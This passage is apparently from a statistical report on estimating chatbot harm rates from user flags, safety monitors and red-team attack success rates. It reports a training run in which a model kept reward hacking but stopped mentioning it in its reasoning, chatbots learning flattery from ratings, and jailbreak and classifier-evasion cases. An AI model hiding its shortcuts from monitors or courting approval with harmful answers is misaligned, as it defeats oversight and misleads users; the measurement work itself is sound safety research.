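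Simulations by Hsiao and Waller suggest that a rough field, one whose correlation fades quickly, is a bigger problem for a map than for an average. With 100 sites in such a field, the shared model reduced the map's typical error from 1.73 to 1.20. A map showing the true average everywhere would have been about as accurate, since the field's standard deviation was 1.22. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from estimating the general level, which is what a harm rate requires. But the simulations chose sites by the same rule the model assumes, and many sites were close together. Flags that are rarely near one another would provide much less information about β.

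### Are conversations selected independently?

Under the Poisson assumption, monitors can cluster only because the air is dirty. Conversations also cluster for other reasons. Someone posts a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and thousands of people copy it. A group that dislikes the chatbot's answers on some subject may agree to flag them all.

A copied jailbreak clusters conversations by adding to the traffic, so a developer who measures examined conversations relative to traffic has already accounted for it. Organised flagging clusters them by changing which conversations get examined, and the model can wrongly fit this as a response to harm. If a campaign targets harmful answers, the flags form dense groups with many harmful verdicts. The model will then overestimate β and correct too far, so the estimated harm rate will be too low.

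A campaign to flag harmless answers distorts the estimate in another way. If it adds 5,000 flags on harmless conversations to the 5,195 in the running example, the harmful share of flagged conversations falls from 3.9% to 2.0%, and an analyst who still uses a flag ratio of 40 will estimate half the true harm rate. With a shared model, the dense groups of harmless verdicts might instead make the estimated preference weak or negative, so the model would correct too little. The direction of the error therefore depends on the campaign's target and the method.

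Hsiao and Waller tested a related problem by placing parent points at random and grouping sites around each one, with larger groups where the field was high. On smooth fields with 100 sites, the shared model reduced the typical error of the map by 30% when sites were independent given the field, but by only 9% when they were grouped. With 800 sites the reductions were 16% and 14%, so more data largely removed the difference. Their groups still depended on the field, whereas a flagging campaign may be unrelated to harm.

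An analyst can remove duplicate flags by treating a campaign's flags as a single decision to examine a topic, but should still count each conversation in the harm rate. If 600 of the 1,000 harmful conversations use the same jailbreak, counting them as one leaves 401 and lowers the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.04%, even though all 600 users received harmful answers.

A more elaborate model could include a second field for clustering unrelated to harm, as the British smoke study did, or it could group flags that share a source. Both additions need information that separates the source from the harm, such as account histories or the times at which flags arrived. Adding parameters without it is risky, because even the simpler model can be unstable. When Hsiao and Waller fitted that model to the 1997 moss data, its estimate of the average lead level was 10.79, higher than any of the 63 readings, which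 peaked at 9.51. Morandi and Viswanathan assume honest feedback and leave coordinated manipulation as an open problem.

Copied jailbreaks also complicate what the field represents. Diggle and colleagues think that most spatial correlation reflects unrecorded causes that vary smoothly, but they mention epidemics as an exception, because infection itself makes nearby places alike. Jailbreaks spread similarly. Two users may get similar harmful answers because one copied the other, and a map of last month's harm may not show where the jailbreak will be next month.

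### Do verdicts depend on how a conversation was selected?

In the spatial model, the error in a reading is independent of the choice of site. User flags violate this assumption because users see the answer before they decide whether to flag it.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt 10% of the time, and users flag 20% of the harmful answers and 0.5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 answers, they flag 20 of the 100 harmful ones and an average of 4.5 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 82% of the flagged answers are harmful. All the answers share a position, and therefore the same S, so the preferential sampling comes entirely from Z. A model that attributes it to S will greatly overestimate the risk at that prompt. If users like the harmful answers and so flag them less often than harmless ones, the model will underestimate the risk.

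Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested a mild form of preferential sampling on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users had scored every response. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

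A developer can partly correct for selection in a way that a city cannot, by running a flagged prompt again many times and judging all the new answers, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with their 150 answers per prompt. In the example, about 10% of the new answers would be harmful, not 82%. Rerunning the prompt removes the effect of choosing answers after seeing them, but it doesn't correct for which prompts users flag, which is the problem the spatial model was designed for. The chatbot must not have changed in the meantime, and long conversations are harder to replay because the user's later messages respond to the original answers.

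Knowing that someone complained can also influence human reviewers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar influence in medicine. It compared clinicians who diagnosed patients alone, with all of an AI's predictions, or with some predictions withheld because they were likely to be wrong. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from relying too much on the AI, but it also made clinicians miss more cases. A reviewer who treats a flag as evidence of harm will confirm too many flags and inflate the estimated harm rate, while one who is tired of false alarms may dismiss real cases. Hiding the flag and mixing in unflagged conversations would remove this influence without any statistical model.

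Automated judges introduce other errors. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had one judge model score the same systems with 12 different sets of instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording the instructions rather than changing their structure or approach. Larsen compared two judge models on the same responses and found that they agreed 89% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

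Such errors distort the estimated harm rate much more in a random sample of conversations than in flagged ones. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful. Among the flagged conversations, 3.85% are harmful and the judge labels 4.4% as harmful. In a random sample, 0.1% are harmful and the judge labels 1.1% as harmful, eleven times the true rate. An analyst who compared the judge's two rates would estimate κ at about 4 instead of 40.

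The usual correction is

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

where q is the share that the judge calls harmful, a is the share of harmful conversations it recognises, and b is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly condemns. When harm is rare, the result depends almost entirely on b. If the analyst in this example thinks b is 0.95% instead of 1%, the corrected harm rate becomes 0.16% instead of 0.1%.

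Measuring b requires harmless conversations like those in the traffic. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a human on 200 responses. Their figures imply that the human labelled 96 of these harmful and that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the other 104, or 16%. Yet the judge flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma's responses as unsafe, so it can't have flagged close to 16% of that model's harmless ones. The 200 responses were probably harder to judge than most. Correcting a harm rate with error rates from a test set with many harmful or borderline cases can therefore make the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected.

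### Does examining conversations change the harm?

Measuring air pollution does not change it, at least during the survey, but developers read flagged outputs in order to change the chatbot. A successful fix removes harm where they have looked.

Suppose the 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example are of two kinds. In 500 of them the harm is obvious, and users flag 36%. In the other 500 it is subtle, and users flag 4%. The total is still 200 harmful flags. The developer then patches the model so that the obvious kind no longer occurs.

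| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful conversations that users flag | 200 | 20 |
| True harm rate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Flag ratio κ | 40 | 8 |
| Harm rate estimated with κ = 40 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The true harm rate has halved, but the number of harmful flags has fallen by 90%. An analyst who keeps using the old flag ratio will estimate a rate one fifth of the true one and overstate the patch's success. Using flags from before the patch makes the new chatbot's harm rate look too high, because they include harm that no longer occurs.

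Users also respond to patches. Someone who is refused may try a softer wording, and in the experiment with Gemma-4-31B, the model refused 284 requests in both of the blunter wordings but answered them in the most indirect one. A patch that covers only the flagged wordings could therefore shift harm to other wordings without reducing it much. People who want the harmful answer have little reason to flag it, so the estimated harm rate after such a patch would probably be too low. Other users may stop flagging because nothing seems to happen, or flag more because their complaints got results, so the overall direction of the error is unknown.

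A richer model could let the field change over time and use the developer's records of when each patch took effect. The British smoke model similarly allowed for changes from year to year. But a chatbot can change overnight, and the developer then needs new evidence about how often users flag the harm that remains.

Morandi and Viswanathan propose monitoring for changes in the mix of topics, the quality within each topic and the share of prompts that fit no cluster, but they have not tested these checks on production data. They also suggest that an estimate of how users respond to good and bad answers can be reused for new versions of a model as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. In the example, κ fell from 40 to 8 even though the buttons and the flag rate for each kind of harm stayed the same, because the patch changed which kinds of harm were left.

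## Flags and ratings from users and monitors

Correcting flagged data requires a value for the flag ratio κ, or information that can replace it, and κ depends on whether the flags come from users or monitors. Users rate an answer because it pleased or annoyed them, while automated monitors flag text that resembles what their designers wanted to detect.

Morandi and Viswanathan describe the people who leave feedback as mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, with complaints far more common than praise. The timing of ratings also matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that came later. They typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. A reviewer who reads only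 the rated reply will miss a harmful answer given ten turns earlier.

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a κ measured on one mix of uses may not hold for another. Ratings do reflect user preferences to some extent, since the predicted chance of a thumbs-up correlated strongly with the output of a separate preference model in a small study.

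### The Cisco study

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco ran their simulation on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4's scores for four answers to each prompt. They counted answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good. All four answers to a prompt belong to the same one of 18 topic clusters, so the clusters reflect what users asked rather than how the model replied.

Each topic c has n answers, of which users rate m and give y a thumbs-up. The basic model has two parts:

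m ~ Binomial(n, s)

y ~ Binomial(m, q)

Here s is the chance that an answer in the topic gets a rating, and q is the share of the topic's answers that are good. The overall quality is the average of q across topics, weighted by each topic's share of all answers. The model assumes that the values of q come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a topic with few ratings also uses ratings from other topics. Within a topic, it assumes that users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. The model is therefore a smoothed version of reweighting by topic.

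The informed model drops that last assumption. Users rate good answers with probability r and bad ones with probability κr, which gives

s = q × r + (1 − q) × κr

This κ is the flag ratio with "bad" in place of "harmful". Each topic now has three unknowns and only two counts, so the model also needs prior distributions. Morandi and Viswanathan centred the prior for r on 7%, with about two thirds of its weight between 4% and 11%. They centred the prior for κ on 2.5, with about two thirds of its weight between 1.4 and 4.6. They gave q no informative prior.

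The simulation drew r at random between 2% and 12% and κ between 1 and 10 for each topic. Simulated users gave a thumbs-up to every good answer they rated and a thumbs-down to every bad one. They rated 16.7% of the answers, a far larger share than users rate in deployed systems. The table shows how well each method recovered the true share of good answers.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
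|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | |
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% | |
| Inverse weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Basic model | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Same r and κ for every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Separate r and κ, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Informed model | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Only the informed model's interval contains the true value. The basic model's failure is more dangerous because its estimate is 26 points too low and its narrow interval doesn't reveal this. A standard test of predictive fit would not have revealed the error either, since the basic and informed models scored almost the same.

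Morandi and Viswanathan then repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates but the same answers, so the true share was 62.5% every time. The informed model's interval contained the true share in all 50 runs, and the basic model's in none. However, the informed intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, compared with 6 for the basic model. A typical informed interval ran from about 37% to 77%, which includes almost any value a developer might have expected.

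### What the priors contribute

The prior for r, the share of good answers that get a thumbs-up, is centred on 7%, the midpoint of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated this default for the simulator. The prior is nearly enough by itself to determine the estimated share of good answers. In the main test, 16.7% of answers got a rating and 26.2% of the ratings were thumbs-up, so 4.37% of all answers got a thumbs-up. If r is 7%, the share of good answers is 4.37% / 7%, or 62.4%. With the same ratings, the estimate would be 44% if r were assumed to be 10%, and 87% if it were assumed to be 5%.

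The informed model's estimate is lower than 62.4%, probably because its other prior was centred on 2.5. The simulated κ was about 3 in a typical topic, but the odds rule implies a ratio of about 4.7 over the whole sample. The estimate was also too low in 45 of the 50 repeated runs.

An operator of a real chatbot would have to choose the priors without a simulator. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading them off a dashboard that shows how often users press each button. If a share u of all answers gets a thumbs-up, a share d gets a thumbs-down and the true quality is q, then

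r = u / q

κ = (d / u) × q / (1 − q)

Both formulas contain q, the quantity the operator wants to know. Morandi and Viswanathan propose assuming that q is about 50%, so r is 2u and κ is d/u. In their example, 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, which gives an r of 10% and a κ of 2.

They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess about q. For any q between 30% and 70%, the κ in their example would be between 0.9 and 4.7. But the centres of the priors still depend on that guess. With r at 10% and κ at 2, a quality of 50% reproduces the dashboard's numbers exactly, and the same happens whatever numbers the dashboard shows. A newly calibrated model would therefore tend to estimate a quality near 50%, with a wide interval, whether the chatbot is good or bad.

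The method is better suited to tracking change. Suppose the operator keeps those priors and, some months later, 6% of answers get a thumbs-up and 8% a thumbs-down. The best-fitting quality is then 60%, up from 50%. Neither figure is reliable, but the rise is informative if users' rating habits have stayed the same.

The test is also easier than real use because Morandi and Viswanathan report their statistics only on the 10,232 of 20,000 answers whose prompts fitted a cluster. The reported errors therefore exclude any error an operator would add by ignoring the rest of the traffic. Changing the clustering settings did not change the methods' order of accuracy.

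The simulations also varied the strength of the preference. When good and bad answers were equally likely to get a rating, the informed model missed the true share by 12.5 points, while the plain average missed by only 2.5. With the strongest preference, where κ ranged up to 30, the informed model missed by 12.9 points and the plain average by 43. The correction therefore helps when users complain much more than they praise, but can increase the error when they don't. κ was never below 1 in the simulations.

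### From answer quality to harm

An error of 4 to 13 percentage points is not a fair guide to how the method would perform on rare harms, even though it would be far larger than a harm rate of 0.1%. When harm is rare, the estimated rate is almost inversely proportional to κ, so the error from the same priors would depend mainly on the factor by which κ could be wrong.

Suppose the analyst of the chatbot with a million conversations has a prior for κ that is centred on the true value of 40 and as wide in relative terms as the one Morandi and Viswanathan used. Its 95% range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, which puts the harm rate between 0.03% and 0.32%. That would rule out the 3.9% estimated from the raw flags, but the range is too wide for a developer to tell whether an update had halved the harm.

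Finding the right centre is harder still. The dashboard method would divide the 200 harmful flags by the 4,995 harmless ones and multiply by (1 − p) / p, where p is the assumed harm rate. This gives a κ of about 4 if p is 1%, and 40 if p is 0.1%. Assuming that half of all conversations are harmful, by analogy with the 50% guess for quality, would give 0.04. The whole plausible range of guesses changed κ by a factor of about 5 in the quality example. Plausible guesses about p differ by much more than that for harm, and the estimate changes directly with the guess.

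### Harms that users do not report

Real users sometimes give bad answers a thumbs-up, which Morandi and Viswanathan's simulated users never do. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that disempowering conversations received an above-average share of thumbs-up. This held whether the chatbot distorted the user's beliefs, made moral judgments for the user or took over personal decisions.

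The share of thumbs-up was still above average in conversations showing that the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average in those showing that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. Users who regretted an action often said so in the conversation, while most of those who had adopted a false belief went on believing it. This is consistent with users reporting the harms they recognise.

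Even some recognised harms go unreported because users recognise them too late. For example, someone who regrets a message a week after sending it may never reopen the conversation to press thumbs-down. The ratings also apply to whole conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

κ can exceed 1 even when conversations that distort users' beliefs get a higher share of thumbs-up than ordinary ones, because κ also depends on how often users rate each kind. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the ordinary conversations they rate and 70% of the distorting ones, and only a thumbs-down counts as a flag. If users are equally likely to rate both kinds, κ is 30/40, or 0.75. If they rate the distorting conversations twice as often, κ is 1.5. Sharma and colleagues measured the share of thumbs-up among ratings, not how often users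 rated each kind of conversation, but they warn that rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones.

Who leaves feedback can also change over time. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. The chatbot or its users may have changed, but Sharma and colleagues also suggest that better models make fewer plain mistakes for people to complain about. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about plain mistakes. If the complaints halve and nothing else changes, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%. A shift between topics cannot explain the rise, because it also appeared within the high-risk topics, but a change in who gives feedback within each topic could still explain it.

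Some users want harmful output and may well give a thumbs-down only to refusals. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines 223 user messages that a moderation system flagged as harassment but a list of hostile phrases did not. A language model judged that only 8.1% of them were aimed at the assistant. The rest were requests for toxic content. Sharma and colleagues' findings do not cover such users, because their first screening step removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

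A single κ hides these differences, as it did for the patch that removed only obvious harms. Suppose 400 of the million-conversation chatbot's 1,000 harmful conversations offend users, who flag 49% of them. In the other 600, users are deceived, flattered or given what they asked for, and they flag only 4. The total is still 200 flags and the overall κ is still 40, but κ is 98 for the offensive conversations and about 1.3 for the others.

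Suppose an update makes the chatbot more agreeable. Offensive conversations fall to 200 and other harmful ones rise to 900, so the total increases by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100. Flags on harmful conversations, however, fall from 200 to about 104. A developer who relied on the flags would conclude that the update had nearly halved the harm. The shared latent process model has the same weakness because its single preference parameter cannot be both strongly positive for insults and close to zero for flattery.

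Replacing users with a model of their preferences may not help. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 synthetic prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers. They then picked the best answer to each prompt using a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Although the model's developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, selecting by its scores did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The scores did not reflect users' apparent preference for such answers, but they would not have worked as a flag for them either.

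### What automated monitors miss

Automated monitors have an advantage over users because a developer can run them on every conversation and record the scores. If reviewers read some conversations at every score, the developer could correct for the monitor's selection by reweighting. In practice, reviewers usually read only conversations above a threshold. Conversations below it have no chance of being read, so reweighting can't account for them.

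In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for cases missed by the safety classifier in Ash, a mental health chatbot. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs several of them. The classifier checks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and is separate from Ash's conversational model, which can offer crisis resources. A language model judge evaluated 20,000 random conversations four times each, and clinicians reviewed those that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

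| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed cases the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases. That is 15% of the genuine cases that the judge flagged if all 456 of the classifier's detections in the table were genuine, and more if some were false alarms. One user devised a code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and the classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code.

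The conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, so a missed case was not necessarily a harmful one. The three failures make up 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations but 0.015% of the 20,000 sampled, so the choice of denominator changes the rate by a factor of 25. In one of the three, the user left positive feedback, writing that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. This was still a failure under the audit's definition, but a system that relied on complaints would not have found it.

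The judge may also miss some kinds of harm. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 random conversations without knowing how the judge had labelled them. The clinicians found six that involved suicide risk or self-harm, and the judge had flagged all six. But with so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of cases the judge detects runs from 54% to 100%.

A low error rate among unflagged conversations can be misleading when harm is rare. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) uses a language model to label discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a second program to flag labels that are probably wrong. Reviewers checked 5,000 of the 122,883 discussions that the second program had not flagged and found 11 errors. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the estimated error rate was 0.105%, or about 129 of the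 unflagged discussions.

An error rate of 0.1% is good for labelling, but it can hide most of the harm in a chatbot's traffic. In the million-conversation example, only 0.08% of the unflagged conversations are harmful, but they include 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A monitor's developer could truthfully report that 99.92% of the conversations it passed were harmless, even though the monitor had missed four fifths of the harmful ones.

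Monitors can also measure something other than the harm in question. The moderation system that flagged the 223 messages as harassment was mostly detecting requests for toxic content, so its flags would be a misleading count of abuse of the assistant. When the list of hostile phrases was used to find jailbreak attempts, 82.4% of its flags were correct, compared with only 1.3% for hate speech. The share of correct flags in a combined total would therefore depend on how many of each kind it included.

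### When training changes what a monitor can see

A monitor can miss more if developers train a model against the signal that the monitor uses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Taking a shortcut, also known as reward hacking, means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

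*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with hacking, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison supports the view that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although it rests on only two runs.

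If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned fell from 89 to 80. That fall is only about 10%, so most of the 61% is probably because the model used fewer telltale words, rather than because it admitted to fewer shortcuts.

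The effect on an estimated rate depends on the monitor. A monitor that detects every openly mentioned shortcut would find 89% of all shortcuts at the start of the run and 64% at the end. A developer who kept correcting with the original 89% would underestimate the final rate by 28%, and one who only counted the words would report a 61% fall even though shortcuts had become more common. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

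Training on user ratings carries a similar risk. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, models that predict users' thumbs-up are unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because they reward the flattery common at the end of conversations. After an experiment with them failed, the developers used the predictions only as an additional score when choosing between candidate answers. A chatbot trained to avoid thumbs-down may learn to give less harmful answers or harmful answers that users like, and thumbs-down would fall in both cases.

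## Red-team prompts and attack success rates

Red-teamers choose prompts before the chatbot answers, whereas users and monitors flag answers it has already given. Red-teamers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced harm. Because these attempts use prompts written to elicit harm, the attack success rate is not the rate of harm in ordinary use.

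### The same risks with different weights

Write h(x) for the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to prompt x. Let D(x) be that prompt's share of deployment traffic and R(x) its share of the red team's attempts. If the judge makes no mistakes, then

p = Σ D(x) × h(x)

attack success rate = Σ R(x) × h(x)

where both sums run over all possible prompts. Suppose there are three kinds of prompt:

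| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic, D | Share of red-team attempts, R | Chance of harm, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 98.9% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Openly harmful request | 1% | 40% | 2% |
| Jailbreak | 0.1% | 50% | 60% |

The harm rate is 0.1% and the attack success rate is 30.8%. Multiplying each term of the attack success rate by D(x)/R(x) gives the harm rate:

p = Σ R(x) × [D(x)/R(x)] × h(x)

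The ratio in brackets is an importance weight. In this example, it is 0.002 for each result on a jailbreak and 9.89 for each result on an ordinary request.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies such weights to a model's answers to a single prompt, where they work well. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They could calculate both because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. They also made sure the altered model could produce any answer the original could. For most prompts, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

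This method estimates h(x), but a harm rate also requires D(x). The researchers forecast the risk on unseen prompts, but they got those prompts by randomly splitting one pool of 7,725 reworded requests. The "deployment" prompts therefore had the same distribution as the test prompts, which a red team can't assume about real traffic.

A red team seldom knows how common its attacks are in deployment. In the example, the harm rate would be about 0.05% if jailbreaks made up 0.01% of traffic and 0.64% if they made up 1%, but the red team's results would be the same in both cases. A jailbreak's share of traffic can also be zero on the day a tester invents it and substantial a week after someone posts it online.

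Weighting cannot correct for prompts that the red team had no chance of trying, a problem statisticians call lack of overlap. If the team in the example skipped ordinary requests, its weighted estimate would be 0.08%, but the untested 98.9% of traffic could add between 0 and 98.9 percentage points.

Slight overlap causes a different problem. Suppose the team makes 1,000 attempts, 100 of them with ordinary requests. The chance that at least one of those 100 produces harm is only about 2%, so the estimate will usually miss the harm from ordinary requests altogether. But if one does, that single answer adds 0.99 percentage points to the estimate, making it about eleven times the true rate.

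Weighting by kind of prompt also assumes that the red team's jailbreaks are as likely to work as the ones users send. Small differences in wording can make this false. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, an innocuous rewording of one request raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%, although this was the highest rate among 25 rewordings.

The chance of harm also depends on the model's settings. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It also found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of these requests. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than it does in deployment.

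### How persistence raises the success rate

Many studies let the attacker try each request several times and count the request as a success if any attempt works. For K independent attempts, each with the same chance q of success,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^K

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of eliciting a harmful response, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 9.5% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000 and 99.3% over 5,000. The harm rate stays at 0.1%, because 5,000 attempts produce about 5 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once may matter more than the harm rate when a single success could be catastrophic.

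*Estimating Tail Risks* shows how much repeated sampling can raise the share of requests that produce harm. It tested several models on 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced harm. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% produced harm at least once. Phi-4 started at a similar rate, 1.0%, but rose only to 27.1%.

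The formula applies to one prompt at a time, because prompts differ in how likely they are to succeed. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. Many attacks almost never worked while others worked fairly often, which a single overall success rate would not show.

Suppose half of a red team's prompts have a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.001% chance. After 1,000 attempts at each, nearly all of the easier prompts have succeeded but only 1% of the harder ones, so the success rate is about 50%. An analyst who put that 50% into the formula would conclude that the chance per attempt was 0.07%. The true average is 0.5%, seven times higher.

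This mixture of easy and hard prompts also changes how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the finding that, averaged over many jailbreak prompts, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially, which is much faster. The average improves more slowly because the prompts that have not yet succeeded are the hard ones.

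### Searches that stop when they succeed

Red-teamers often choose their next prompt after seeing how the model answered the last one. The spatial model doesn't allow for this, because its sampling intensity does not depend on the readings.

Suppose a tester rewords each harmful request until the model complies, then moves on to the next. Each rewording has a 50% chance of working for request A and a 1% chance for request B. The tester will need about 2 attempts for A and 100 for B, so most of the prompts will be where the model is safest. A shared latent process model would probably estimate a negative preference parameter β, as if the tester preferred safe areas. Another tester might respond to each success by trying many similar prompts, which would make β look positive. Both testers are looking for harm, but the estimates have opposite signs because the testers follow different stopping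 rules.

The stopping rule also affects the success rate itself. If the first tester repeats the whole search many times, the results will support three very different figures:

| What the tester counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Requests that eventually succeeded | 100% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 2.0% |
| Average chance per attempt for A and B | 25.5% |

A complete log would make the problem easier to solve. If the tester chose each prompt using only answers in the log, the results for untried prompts are missing at random in Rubin's sense. An analyst with a correct model of h(x) could then estimate h(x) without modeling the tester's choices. In the example, the analyst could estimate the chances of 50% and 1% from the numbers of attempts. This doesn't work if the tester saved only the successes or followed hunches that the log doesn't record. Even with a complete log, the analyst can't tell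 how often users send such prompts.

Stopping at the first success also magnifies the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a search of up to 100 attempts has a 63% chance of ending in an apparent success even if every answer is harmless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A check that looked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language model judge counted 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

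### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to compare models, which doesn't require knowing the harm rate in deployment, but even these comparisons can be invalid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each reported rate as an estimate of a probability that the people reporting it should define. The definition has to state what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each harmful goal, and what resources they have. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if the tests measure those probabilities accurately.

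Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons often fail to meet the first condition. One study reported an 89% success rate for its new method against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the one that scored as most harmful, while the established attack generated only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

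They then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They had Llama 2 7B answer each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is approximate, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness could have come from repeated attempts.

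Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that reworded requests and one that hid them in fictional scenes. Rewording had a success rate 32 percentage points higher when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the fictional attack only one. When both could generate up to five, its success rate was 50 points lower. The new limit also reduced rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

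The prompts can cause the second condition to fail. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a chatbot can safely answer. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They judged seven to be borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests may show that a model is helpful rather than unsafe.

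A judge that is equally accurate on two models can also bias the comparison if its false positive and false negative rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each produce harm in 50% of attacks and a judge that is right 80% of the time about both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second model's.

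Success rates from actual judges can differ by much more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to the language model judge. They read Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, which contained no refusal but gave an attacker nothing useful.

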